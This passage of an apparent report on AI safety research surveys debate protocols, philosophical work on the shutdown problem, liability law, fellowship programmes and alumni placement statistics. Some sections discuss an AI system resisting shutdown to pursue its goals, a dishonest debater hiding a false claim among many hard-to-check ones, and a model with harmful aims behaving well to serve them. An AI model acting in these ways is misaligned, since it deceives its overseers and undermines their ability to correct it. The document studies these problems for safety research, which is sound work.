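The original proof let the honest debater use exponentially many steps, which no real AI system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the task is, so a person checking a long legal contract would read only a few sentences. The method works only if the debaters can write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

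After running experiments, Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that debates that leave most of the argument unwritten have another weakness. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many claims that are too hard to check, and the opponent knows that one of them must be false but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob, the estimator, find the false claim. Instead, he assigns a probability to each claim made by Alice, the prover, and she must pick a probability she thinks is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so she loses. But she can also lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn its conclusion.

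An early version had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined this sensitivity. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and became co-authors. Few AI safety organisations employ people who could have found and fixed it.

The same three theorists and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind then produced a simpler method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has more than a one in four chance of picking a false one. The debate then continues about that paper.

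If Bob has a one in four chance of finding the false claim at each of three levels of Alice's argument, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance. With 99 claims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, her majority is so small that one false example could reverse the result. The rules let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to such errors, and she then loses even if she is right.

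Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 rules guaranteed success only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so any substantial improvement will require assumptions about how people judge.

Theorists have also studied how much of a debate the judge must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, including some at Haifa and Rutgers, proved that the judge needs to read only 33 bits to decide any yes-or-no question that a circuit of a billion logic gates can answer.

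Chen, Kalai and Xi, three theorists at MIT, doubt that debate is the right approach, because it needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Their paper *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that one system can be enough if a few wrong human answers would not change the result. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if more than 5% of the answers behind it are wrong. If it is false, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. The harder part of the proof shows how to stop the system from altering the questions.

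### Philosophy: what it means for a system to have a goal

Safety researchers have long argued that an AI system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Whether that follows depends on what it means to have a goal. In decision theory, an agent with a goal prefers some outcomes to others and acts on those preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which features of an agent's preferences would make it resist shutdown.

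*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes six assumptions behind one answer to the problem. One is that the agent's preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Another is that it plans by reasoning backwards from its last decision. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and will cause its shutdown if it thinks it would do better switched off.

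Thornley turned a general worry into a list of conditions that a designer could try to remove. Suppose a robot can deliver ten parcels in a full day, or four if someone switches it off at noon. If it prefers ten parcels to four, it has a reason to disable the switch. A designer could instead make it prefer more parcels only when it compares days of equal length, with no preference between a full day and a half day. It would then work hard however long it had, but gain nothing by disabling the switch.

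Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends them, using a model in which a person tells a robot both what they want and whether to shut down. A common objection is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, so a capable system would fill in the gaps. Thornley disputed the mathematical basis of that objection in his 2023 draft, *There are No Coherence Theorems*.

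Other philosophical work questions theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which imply that avoiding shutdown is the best course for most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what holds for most possible goals tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Similarly, most sequences of legal chess moves are terrible, but a trained player does not choose moves at random. This objection weakens one argument that AI systems will be dangerous, but it does not show that trained systems are safe.

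Philosophy cannot settle which preferences a language model has, or whether it has any. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), because a system with harmful aims may behave well when doing so serves those aims. Researchers therefore also have to study the model's inner workings, which takes machine learning skills.

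### Social science, law and policy

The debate theorems assume that people correctly judge the final, simple claim in a debate. A psychologist could test this by randomly assigning people to read either one AI system's argument or a debate between two systems. If 60% of those who read one argument answered correctly, and debate raised that to 70%, the experiment would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interviews could then show why some people who read the debate still answered incorrectly.

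Lawyers can study what gives companies a reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-10,000 risk of an accident that would cost the public $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected cost is only $10 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

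Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked on this problem at PIBBSS, a research fellowship for people from other disciplines. *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan's account of the 2023 fellowship, describes his proposal to combine strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody proves it was careless, with punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. If the company in the example also had a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident through the same risky conduct, punitive damages of about $20 billion for that accident would make up the missing $990 million. A court would still need technical experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened.

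Policy researchers can study whether a rule would work in practice. Suppose a law required AI companies to report serious incidents within three days. A researcher could interview officials and company staff to find out whether anyone in government would have time to act on the reports, and how easily a company could avoid reporting an incident by calling it minor.

### Programmes that recruit these people

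PIBBSS mainly admits people who have or are finishing a doctorate, in subjects from ecology to linguistics. In 2023 it paired 18 fellows with 11 mentors. They worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then spent six weeks together in Prague. Each fellow wrote three reports on their plans, their progress and how the project might fail. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single model lacks. The organisers had more success with neuroscience and evolutionary theory than with the study of social systems.

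The next PIBBSS fellowship runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 places. It offers $3,000 a month plus housing, flights and meals on workdays, and applicants don't need to bring a project. PIBBSS says former fellows have gone to places including Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. Its parent organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence, has also advertised a postdoctoral post in the mathematics of interpretability, with mentors from two research institutes in Toronto and a salary of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

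The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran a fellowship in 2023 for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors of philosophy. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote 18 papers on subjects such as how to keep an AI system willing to accept correction, and started a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a technical workshop and some competition prizes, so the grant paid at most about $80,000 per paper. Some fellows already had academic careers, including Cameron Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark.

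Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds teams of established researchers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to let AI agents model critical systems and prove those systems safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theorists at Oxford, York, Pisa, Tallinn and elsewhere, and a few independent researchers. They are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe a machine, define what counts as safe, and write proofs that a computer can check. Some projects have closed, including one on learning theory.

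Mirco Giacobbe's team at Birmingham works on a kind of proof called a supermartingale certificate. If an AI system controls a chemical plant, for example, a certificate gives every state of the plant a risk score of zero or more, and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. If the score starts at 0.01 and never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. Suitable scores may be very hard to find, though they are much easier to check. But the guarantee fails if the model of the plant leaves out something that matters.

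GovAI's three-month fellowships take people at the start of their careers and experienced professionals new to AI governance. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows who took part from January to April 2026. One of them, Eleni Angelou, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2023.

Research fellows at GovAI spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a topic with a supervisor, and they may write a report, a journal article or an opinion piece, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a separate track for people who want to do other kinds of work, with projects set by GovAI or a partner. Partners in summer 2026 included the AI Security Institute. Former fellows of GovAI's Washington programme work in government, think tanks, AI companies and universities, according to GovAI's *DC Winter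 Fellowship 2027*.

Two other programmes place people in policy organisations. The Horizon fellowship brings specialists in AI and other new technologies into federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. The Talos fellowship trains people for AI policy work in Europe and helps them find placements, many in Brussels. During placements, fellows mostly help with their hosts' daily work, which gives them the direct experience of government that some employers want but leaves less time for original research.

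### What researchers report about studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why so little research on AI safety and ethics collects data from people. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical and philosophical questions. About 71% worked in universities, and most were in North America or Europe.

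Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their ability to do such studies, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

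Some supervisors opposed such studies. One doctoral student planned to work the social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another avoided studying people because she wanted to be accepted as a theorist and expected colleagues to dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

Technical researchers favoured studies with human participants less than social researchers did, and they worked across disciplines less often than people in other fields. Yet every group wanted to do more human research than it was doing. Bo and colleagues warn that simply requiring such research would lead to "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make weak evidence look sound.

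They also argue that AI safety fellowships "reflect the field's methodological insularity" and should add places for people who do research with human participants. The criticism is plausible, but the study didn't examine any fellowship's admissions or projects. About half of the presentations from one MATS cohort were on interpretability, which gives the criticism some support, but PIBBSS and GovAI recruit much more broadly. Counting how many projects at each fellowship collect data from people would be a fairer test.

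The results may not represent the whole field. Few participants came from companies, and those who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in studies with human subjects. Everyone on the research team had done such studies, which gave them expertise but also a reason to value the method.

### Three ways to use a specialist

An organiser can teach machine learning to a specialist from another field, pair them with an engineer, or restate the safety problem so that they can solve it within their own discipline.

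Retraining lets specialists test their own ideas. At PIBBSS, Guillaume Corlouer compared a mathematical theory of learning with simulated training runs. Its predictions held in some cases but seemed to conflict with the results when training got stuck. If he had not been able to run the simulations, he would have needed someone else to find the conflict. Retrained specialists can also apply for more jobs.

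However, retraining takes time away from what a specialist does best and puts them in competition with people who have studied machine learning for years. Selectors may also mark them down because their research experience is in another field, as the physicist's example showed. Retraining makes most sense early in a career, when a specialist has less expertise to leave unused.

Pairing lets a specialist contribute sooner. One PIBBSS mentor was excited about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability but had no definite project. The fellow found several promising projects and carried one out. But another PIBBSS fellow learned that methods from neuroscience don't transfer directly to artificial networks, and some may be of no use there. Pairing also needs engineers who want to collaborate, and Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers do so least. The partnership may end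 with the fellowship unless both people have jobs that let them continue.

Debate is the best example of restating a problem, because complexity theorists could improve the rules without training an AI model, and other theorists could check their proofs. The main danger is that the restated problem may leave out something important. The 2018 version ignored the debaters' limited computing power, and experiments revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises from that limit. The later theorems still don't show that people judge the final claims well.

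Restating a problem for another field also requires someone who knows both fields well enough to decide what to leave out, as Irving did for debate. Such people are scarce, but theorists at several universities can work on one good restatement for years, while an engineer paired with a specialist usually helps only one project at a time. Restatement works best when the problem has a precise mathematical form. A psychologist studying how people respond to an AI system needs a working system, and so probably an engineer.

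### Making a career between disciplines

Specialists who work on AI safety may struggle to find a department that gives them credit for it. A neuroscientist who studies language models for three years may have too few neuroscience papers for a neuroscience post and too little engineering experience for a computer science post. Bo and colleagues interviewed a researcher who worked between theoretical AI and the study of how people use computers, and who found the two fields' publishing customs incompatible.

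The problem is smaller where researchers in the home discipline consider the questions part of their field. Fellows of the Center for AI Safety started the special issue and also published in philosophy journals, and a theorem about debate is a result in complexity theory. Before recruiting anyone, an organiser should ask which journals would take the work and which departments would hire someone who had published there.

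In the survey, effects on careers averaged only 0.9 and effects on publication 1.0, well below the averages for time and money. These obstacles may matter less than people assume. But the survey couldn't include researchers who had already left the field because of them, and students who depend on one supervisor may be affected more than the average respondent.

A supervisor from one discipline may be unable to judge a student's work in another. Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision and paid visits to other research groups. Joint supervisors should agree at the start what the thesis has to contain, or the student may have to satisfy two sets of requirements.

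Referees can misjudge work from outside their own discipline. A computer scientist might reject an interview study because it has only ten participants, although ten careful interviews can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to measure. A social scientist might approve an experiment without noticing that the model had seen the test questions during training. Editors should invite referees from both disciplines and ask each to judge the part they understand. Until more of them do, authors can ask a colleague from the other discipline to check the paper before submitting it.

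### The cost in mentors' time

Mentors are already scarce, and a newcomer from another discipline may need more of their time than a computer science graduate does. In the earlier example, ten mentors could supervise 20 juniors. If each newcomer needed twice as much time, the same mentors could supervise only ten. A programme that admits one person from each of ten disciplines may also have nobody who can judge most of the projects.

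This objection is strongest for beginners. PIBBSS mostly takes experienced researchers, and some of its mentors had little to do. One reported an excellent result with "very little effort from me in terms of guidance". The organisers also let a handful of fellows work without a mentor if they had a promising project and had shown they could work independently. Nora and Dusan judged that this worked well and could relieve some of the shortage. However, they were assessing their own programme and chose which comments to publish.

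Senior specialists can also become mentors themselves. If a law professor learns the technical background with ten hours of a mentor's help, and then supervises two students on AI liability for several years, the field gains far more supervision than the mentor provided. A doctoral student in law would need as much help at the start and could not supervise anyone for years. An organiser with few mentors should therefore begin with professors in one or two disciplines, and admit students from those disciplines once the professors can supervise them.

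## Where graduates have gone to work

Most of what outsiders know about where graduates of AI safety programmes go to work comes from the programmes themselves. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The others with surveys gave percentages without stating how many people had answered.

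### What MATS alumni reported

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, all of which came before the winter 2023–24 cohort. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, of whom 78%, or about 56, were doing alignment work. That figure includes independent researchers, who often live on grants. Only 49% of respondents, or about 35, held a post. Few respondents did capabilities research.

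The result therefore differs by 29 percentage points depending on how an AI safety job is defined. A funder who wants to know whether alumni are still doing research could reasonably use the 78%, but an institute that wants to know how many have been hired should use the 49%, because the higher figure counts someone on a six-month grant the same as someone in a permanent job.

MATS also followed up with the 36 fellows who stayed for its spring 2024 extension, and 18 answered about five months after it ended. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for a PhD, and three had no paid position. One had co-founded a new safety organisation, Decode Research. MATS puts the share at technical safety organisations at 6% in one place but the share at established organisations at about 17% in another, so between one and three respondents had such jobs.

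MATS classed 11 of the 18 (61%) as working full time on AI safety and another four as doing some work related to it. At most four people had joined or founded an organisation, so at least seven of the 11 must have been independent researchers or doctoral students. The four doing some related work apparently include someone who was building skills in industry outside AI safety.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a leading laboratory, but not in safety, and at least one who had aimed for a laboratory was unemployed. Two people who had planned to do doctorates were doing them. MATS could make these comparisons for only some of the group because just 16 fellows had answered its earlier survey about their plans.

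In that earlier survey, at least 60% of respondents worried about whether they were technically ready. Some pointed out that the top laboratories asked for three to five years of engineering experience, which four more months of research would not supply. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to its own failure to prepare people for leaving, and planned to offer more career coaching and help with backup plans. However, only three people out of 18 were unemployed, and if the 18 were a random sample of a much larger group, the true unemployment rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%.

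In its 2025 call for applicants to its ninth cohort, MATS claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND. MATS also said that 10% of these alumni had co-founded a start-up that was still active. The laboratories have hired many more people since 2024, so these graduates' experience may be out of date.

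The 80% may not be a real improvement on the 2024 figure of 78%, because "safety or security" may cover more jobs than "alignment". Ryan Kidd of MATS told Thomas-Walters in 2026 that an updated analysis was under way. Until it appears, the older figure deserves more weight because readers know how many people it describes.

### What the missing answers could change

About 85 alumni, more than half of the total, did not reply to the 2024 survey. This estimate assumes that the 72 who replied were 46% of all alumni, which puts the total at about 157. The table shows how the 78% changes under different assumptions about those 85.

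| Assumption about the 85 who did not reply | Number of them in alignment work | All alumni in alignment work | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None work in the field | 0 | 56 | 36% |
| They do so at half the respondents' rate | 33 | 89 | 57% |
| They do so at the same rate | 66 | 122 | 78% |
| All work in the field | 85 | 141 | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. Most alumni were working in the field if about 23 of the 85 who did not reply were, which seems a safe guess. The true share was probably below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. But some successful alumni may have been too busy to reply, which would raise the true share.

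A larger survey with the same response rate would not solve this problem. With ten times as many alumni and 46% of them replying, the range would still run from 36% to 90%. The usual margin of error, about ten points either way for 72 people, covers only chance variation in random sampling and excludes any bias from people choosing whether to reply.

Looking up a few of the missing alumni would help much more. If MATS had picked 20 of the 85 at random, found all of them and learned that ten were working in the field, its best estimate of the share of all alumni in the field would have been 63%, with a likely range of roughly 50% to 75%. One person could do this search in a few days with public profiles and some emails.

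The follow-up of the extension had a similar gap, as 18 of the 36 people did not respond. Of the 18 who did, 11 were in full-time safety work, so the share for all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. ML4Good, which runs boot camps, told Thomas-Walters that the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment that included its response rate and an attempt to adjust for people who had not replied.

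### A newer MATS survey with unusable columns

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, and published the results in unsigned analyses in May 2026. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. The table covers the 106 respondents whom MATS could match to an application from the fourth cohort onwards.

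One column of the table gives the share of people at an "AI safety org" and another the share at a "frontier lab". Across all cohorts, these shares amount to about 101 and 86 of the 106 people, so at least 81 would have to be counted in both. That could happen if MATS counts a company such as Anthropic as a safety organisation, but the published page doesn't define either term. The accompanying text gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", although the table shows at least 83% for every cohort.

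The entry for the eighth cohort's extension is the hardest to believe, because the table shows all 18 respondents working at a leading laboratory. The cohort began in summer 2025, the same quarter as the survey, so many of these people were probably still MATS fellows or had only just finished. The column may record something other than a current employer, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how many MATS alumni work at the laboratories.

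The table's funding figures are easier to interpret. Of the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth cohorts, 18 reported receiving a grant after MATS, compared with 7 of the 33 from the eighth. Earlier fellows usually had to raise outside money for the extension and have also had longer to win grants. MATS treated a blank answer as "no", so some grants may be missing.

Respondents also chose what had helped them most. Thirty-two named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These counts conflict with the statement in the written summary that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials.

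### A study of 647 LinkedIn profiles

Chris Clay assembled what Thomas-Walters calls the largest alumni dataset in the field. He searched LinkedIn for people who listed one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Talos and PIBBSS, and read 647 profiles, some of which belonged to current fellows. About 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profit organisations.

Clay warned that these two results were only a rough indication. He had produced them quickly, using AI tools to extract the data. He judged who worked in AI safety without a formal definition, so the results might include, for example, people who had moved to a second fellowship or who held general policy jobs that touched on AI.

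Thomas-Walters dates Clay's study to January 2024, but it must be later. Clay found 218 people from MATS and estimated that his profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. In January 2024 MATS had about 157 alumni and 63 fellows who had just started, so 218 would have been nearly everyone. A reader of the published study compared the 218 with 446 MATS alumni, a figure from MATS's call for summer 2026 applicants, which closed on 18 January. Clay therefore probably published the study around the start of 2026, using data from the previous summer.

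Searching profiles doesn't depend on alumni answering a survey, but it also misses some of them. One reader suggested that people who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profile because a new employer wouldn't recognise it. The reader also suggested that some senior people remove it, perhaps to receive fewer messages from strangers, but thought this less likely to explain the gap. If the missing alumni worked in the field at half the rate of those Clay found, the share of all alumni working in it would be between 53% and 60%.

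#### How many went to the leading laboratories

In reply to a reader's question, Clay estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at the laboratories but not on a team explicitly devoted to safety. This is the best available figure for graduates doing other work there. Some of them may still do research that bears on safety, since the estimate depends on how each person describes their job.

Clay did not report how many people worked on the laboratories' safety teams, but his other results imply an upper limit. If 80% of the 647 people worked in AI safety, and more than half of those 518 or so were at non-profits, fewer than 259 were at companies, governments and universities. Even if all of them worked at the laboratories, adding the 30 people in other roles would bring the laboratories' share to less than 45% of the dataset. The real share was probably far lower, because the UK's AI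 Security Institute, universities and small safety companies also hired from these fellowships. This limit depends on how accurately Clay sorted the employers, which he did quickly.

#### Moving from one fellowship to another

The records of movement between fellowships are more reliable because they depend less on judgment. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 afterwards, including 13 who had done both. The table gives the six largest groups.

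| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Research | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as before. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another one before, which suggests that people tend to reach MATS later in their training. The most common moves were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Clay had chosen fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, so he was surprised that more than one in ten fellows did another.

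Several readers were less concerned. One argued that some people need six months of paid training to change careers and others need three. Another compared repeated fellowships to undergraduates' internships at different companies, and reported that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. A third asked how many people return mainly for the money and would do better with a research grant, but nobody has asked the fellows.

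The true rates of repeat participation are probably higher, because people still in a fellowship have not had time to do another, and those who reach a competitive programme may leave earlier, less selective ones off their profiles. One person who attends three fellowships and then gets a job can count towards all three placement rates.

### What the other fellowships publish

LASR Labs has the highest published placement rate. It claims in a recruitment post for its winter 2027 programme that 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI team that evaluates dangerous capabilities. According to Thomas-Walters, the 90% figure appears only in recruitment posts, and LASR has never published a report on its results. Each LASR cohort has 12 to 16 people, so one person changes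 a cohort's rate by six to eight percentage points. "Gone on to work" could also include people who have since left the field.

Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) moved into roles "directly contributing" to AI policy and safety between 2022 and 2025. They work at the EU's AI Office, the OECD, national parliaments and think tanks such as RAND Europe. The figure comes from an appeal for donations, so Talos had a reason to present it favourably. Talos also pays for six-month placements, at about €20,000 each, and it is unclear from the appeal whether these count as roles. If they do, some of the 58 may have been in temporary jobs that Talos funded.

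In the same appeal, Talos reports that it came second among sources of AI policy staff in a 2025 survey of hiring needs by 80,000 Hours, and that many of its partners have taken fellows from every cohort since 2022. Partners that return probably find the fellows useful, though free labour is also an incentive.

ERA and GovAI publish the names of their alumni's employers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of the more than 200 people its programmes have supported. Four are at GovAI, three at the UK's AI Security Institute and two each at RAND and the Institute for Law & AI. None is listed at a leading laboratory. But ERA chose these 27 because they work on reducing risks from advanced AI, so the list shows successes rather than typical outcomes. It is also out of date, as it lists Claire Dennis at GovAI while a profile on the same page places her at Microsoft, working on AI governance.

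GovAI reports that alumni went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and governments in the US, the EU and the UK as destinations. Applicants can use these lists to see which jobs are possible, but the lists don't show what share of fellows found work in the field.

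BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of those roles and no count of the graduates. BlueDot's totals on the 80,000 Hours page work out to 14%, but that figure is for full-time AI safety jobs, so the two percentages may describe different things. Thomas-Walters also found that several organisations, which she did not name, gave different figures on different pages. She attributed this to old numbers being left in place after the evidence was updated.

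### A company that hires its own fellows

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company to work full time on AI safety. It says it also helped many others move into full-time safety work elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

According to a job advertisement from Anthropic, 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. The two figures are compatible, since offers varied between cohorts and some people may have declined. The company knows from its payroll who joined, so missing survey answers do not affect this rate. What happened to the remaining fellows, perhaps 65%, is unknown.

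An independent fellowship can't offer its own graduates jobs on this scale. Anthropic can watch a person work for four months before deciding, and mentors can request the people they want to keep. Participants in the 2024 MATS extension had to apply from outside, which partly explains why none of those who planned to join a laboratory had clearly done so. Demand for staff had also grown by the time Anthropic's programme began. A rate of 35% at one employer is impressive as recruitment, but it measures the supply of researchers to Anthropic, not whether universities and public institutes are worse off as a result.

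### No comparable record of doctoral students

No published study appears to track where AI safety doctoral students go after they graduate. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit awards a doctorate. York's first students should finish in 2028, and the Future of Life Institute names only 17 doctoral fellows, the earliest from 2022, so neither could yet supply much data. Professors at Berkeley and elsewhere have been supervising students on AI safety for longer, but nobody has compiled data on their graduates' careers.

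Fellowship surveys record who went on to a doctorate, but not where they worked afterwards. The four people from the MATS extension who were studying for PhDs counted as employed, although they will be looking for work again in a few years. A survey five months after a fellowship is too early to show whether they will become professors, join a company or leave the field.

A record of doctoral graduates should be easier to compile than Clay's. Universities publish theses with the author's name and usually the supervisor's, so a researcher could list every thesis that a chosen group of AI safety professors supervised over ten years. The list would include people who later left the field and would never answer an AI safety survey. At 20 minutes per person, looking up 150 graduates would take 50 hours. The list would omit students who left before finishing, so their universities would have to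 supply those numbers.

### One cohort, three placement rates

The following invented cohort of 50 shows how much a programme can change its placement rate through its choice of definition.

| Situation one year after the fellowship | Graduates |
|---|---|
| Safety team at a leading laboratory | 6 |
| Other work at a leading laboratory | 2 |
| Non-profit safety institute | 10 |
| Government safety institute | 4 |
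| PhD on AI safety | 5 |
| Independent safety research on a grant | 8 |
| Another AI safety fellowship | 3 |
| Job outside the field | 4 |
| Unemployed | 2 |
| Unknown | 6 |

Organisers could report that 82% of graduates were working in AI safety if they counted students, grant holders and people in another fellowship along with salaried staff (36 people in all) and left out the six graduates whose outcomes were unknown. If they counted only salaried safety jobs and kept all 50 graduates in the total, the rate would be 40%, or 28% if they also excluded jobs at the leading laboratories.

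All three figures are accurate, and each could be useful to a funder. Someone trying to build capacity outside the companies would care most about the 28%, together with the five doctoral students and the eight people whose grants will run out. If a programme publishes the whole table, with the date it checked and the number of people it could not find, readers can calculate the rate they need. It should fix the categories before the cohort starts, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. It can also ask on the application form for permission to look up applicants' public profiles later, which would leave fewer people in the last row.

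## Keeping trained researchers in universities and public institutes

Universities and public institutes compete with companies for the researchers they train. No published series seems to follow AI safety researchers alone, so the best figures cover AI or computing as a whole. In North America, 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies also hired about eight times as many AI professors by the late 2010s as they had in 2006.

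The table gives newer figures for the United States and Canada from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI.

| First job of new AI PhDs | 2010 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 153 | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 61 | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Industry's share | 49% | 70% | 77% | 72% | 65% |

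Industry's share of graduates has fallen since 2022, although companies hired slightly more of them. There were 80 more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, and academia took 66 more. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. Government institutes have gained little, since only nine graduates took government jobs in 2024.

The improvement may already be over. Among all new computing PhDs from a fixed group of American departments, industry's share rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. These figures, like the AI figures above, come from the association's yearly Taulbee Survey. Departments did not know what kind of job 28% of their 2025 graduates had taken, so part of the change may reflect which graduates they could trace. About 73% of American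 departments answer the survey in an average year, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

The number of AI PhDs also depends heavily on the definition. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 4,854 American graduates with AI-relevant doctorates in 2022, about 13 times the number in the table. Yet it reports that 70% took private-sector jobs in 2023, close to the table's 72%.

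Few professors leave for companies outright. In 2025, computing departments reported losing 267 faculty members, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Of these, 105 retired, 101 moved to another academic post, and only 20 took a job outside academia. Departments hired 55 people from industry that year, many of them for teaching or other posts that cannot lead to tenure.

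Even a few departures can do a lot of damage. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* tracked AI researchers through their publications and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. A department may have to stop admitting AI safety students if the only professor who supervises them leaves.

### What the alternatives pay

Pay is the easiest cause to measure. In July 2025, the median American computing postdoc had a nine-month salary of $66,504 and the median assistant professor had one of $131,032, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. The table converts these salaries to twelve months at the same monthly rate, although not every professor finds paid work for the summer.

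The British figures come from job advertisements. The first two posts are at the Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the next three are at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Research Engineer* gives the pay at level 4, and IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* gives it at levels 6 and 7. The conversion assumes $1.30 to the pound.

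| Post | Advertised or median pay | Full year in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| American postdoc in computing | $66,504 for nine months | $89,000 |
| American assistant professor in computing | $131,032 for nine months | $175,000 |
| Research associate, Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,465 | $59,000–$67,000 |
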